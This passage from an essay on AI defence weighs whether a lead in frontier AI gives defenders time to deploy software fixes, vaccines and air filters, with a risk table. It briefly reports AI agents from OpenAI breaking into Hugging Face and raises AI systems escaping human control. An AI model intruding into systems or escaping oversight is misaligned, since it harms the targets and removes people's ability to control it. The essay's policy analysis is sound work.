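Even so, a fix can help attackers before it protects users. Firefox is open source, so its developers publish a fix in the code before most people receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. Keeping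 the reports private protects them less if a cheap model can work out the bug from the fix, so software makers will have to get updates to users much sooner after publishing the code.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, researchers conventionally give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, or wait about 45 days after a fix is released so that users can install it. If the maker took nearly all of the 90 days and users then needed the 45, the process would take about four and a half months, which is close to the shortest estimates of the lead in AI. The 90 and 45 days are deadlines rather than measured times, and hospital equipment or factory controllers may go years without an update.

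Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. By January 2022, about half the world's people had completed a first course, but in the poorest countries fewer than one in ten had received even one dose. All this happened after the virus had appeared. During a lead in AI, scientists can start on a vaccine before an attack only if they can tell which germ an attacker is likely to make, or if the vaccine works against a whole class of germs.

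Air filters avoid that problem, but installing them is slow. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If contractors could refit 20,000 a week, which is only a guess, the work would take more than five and a half years, not counting homes. Portable filters and masks would be much quicker to distribute if they were already stockpiled.

The table applies the constant-risk formula to these times. It assumes that defenders start work on the first day of the lead, that attackers get the capability on the last day, and that the chance of a serious attack is 20 per cent a year from then on.

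| Defence | Months needed | Risk before it is ready, no lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 4.5 | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| First doses of a vaccine | 11 | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| Vaccine for half the world | 24 | 33% | 28% | 25% |
| Filters in US commercial buildings | 68 | 68% | 66% | 64% |

A seven-month lead removes all of the risk in the first row and very little in the last. In reality, the filters would start to help long before every building had them, and the software fix would protect only those who installed it.

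Some biological defences are software and can be updated quickly, as in 2025, when an update helped DNA suppliers catch AI-redesigned proteins. A leading model could search for similar gaps in screening, and suppliers could close them within a few months.

### If AI speeds up both sides

AI will also help people invent defences. In software, it could plausibly speed up defence as much as attack, since a model can write and test a fix as well as find the flaw. But for vaccines, design is already the quick part. Moderna's scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Most of the following eleven months went on testing it in people and learning to make it in bulk, so a model that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days.

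AI might shorten the trials, for instance by predicting side effects, but regulators would have to trust the predictions, and volunteers would still take weeks to respond to the doses. An attacker doesn't run safety trials, and he needs only one working germ, whereas defenders need billions of doses.

Buterin expects AI to help builders as much as attackers. If robots could refit a million buildings a week, the last row of the table would look like the first. But there are still far too few factories and robots to do this. If AI speeds up the design of weapons before it speeds up construction, the people waiting for filters will be in more danger than before.

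It also matters who gets the faster tools. Anthropic's model made finding flaws so much faster that volunteers couldn't keep up with the reports. The cheapest improvement might be to pay more maintainers, or to have the model write and test a fix before reporting a flaw. Phil Estes, an Amazon engineer quoted by Higgins, thinks the hardest step would still be working with the people who run each project, because open source has always depended on trust.

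### When a few months are enough

A lead is enough when defenders can fix a weakness and get the fix to nearly everyone who needs it before attackers catch up. Browsers that update themselves come close to meeting this standard, but a browser maker that misses a flaw can still fix it after the first attack. If one missed flaw could devastate civilization, even a defence as good as Mozilla's would have to be far more complete.

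For vaccines, filters and neglected computer systems, a lead mainly delays the danger. Defenders can use the delay to begin work that takes years, provided somebody pays for it and continues it after the lead ends. Toner admits that this may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that everyone already has much better at hacking. Against a persistent vulnerability, even seven months is too short to set up the alternative, preventive policing, which Bostrom thinks would take years.

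Defenders sometimes have no lead to use. Pilz and his co-authors expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in expensive general-purpose models, but small specialised ones may be an exception. The protein-prediction program AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out around the same time, so a university could develop a dangerous biological tool before any large company noticed the possibility. A lead in AI models also helps little once a model has produced a simple recipe for a weapon, because the recipe can spread in a day and people can follow it without a model.

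A lead also doesn't protect against whoever holds it. When agents from OpenAI, one of the leading developers, broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download. Toner is much less hopeful about adaptation if AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.
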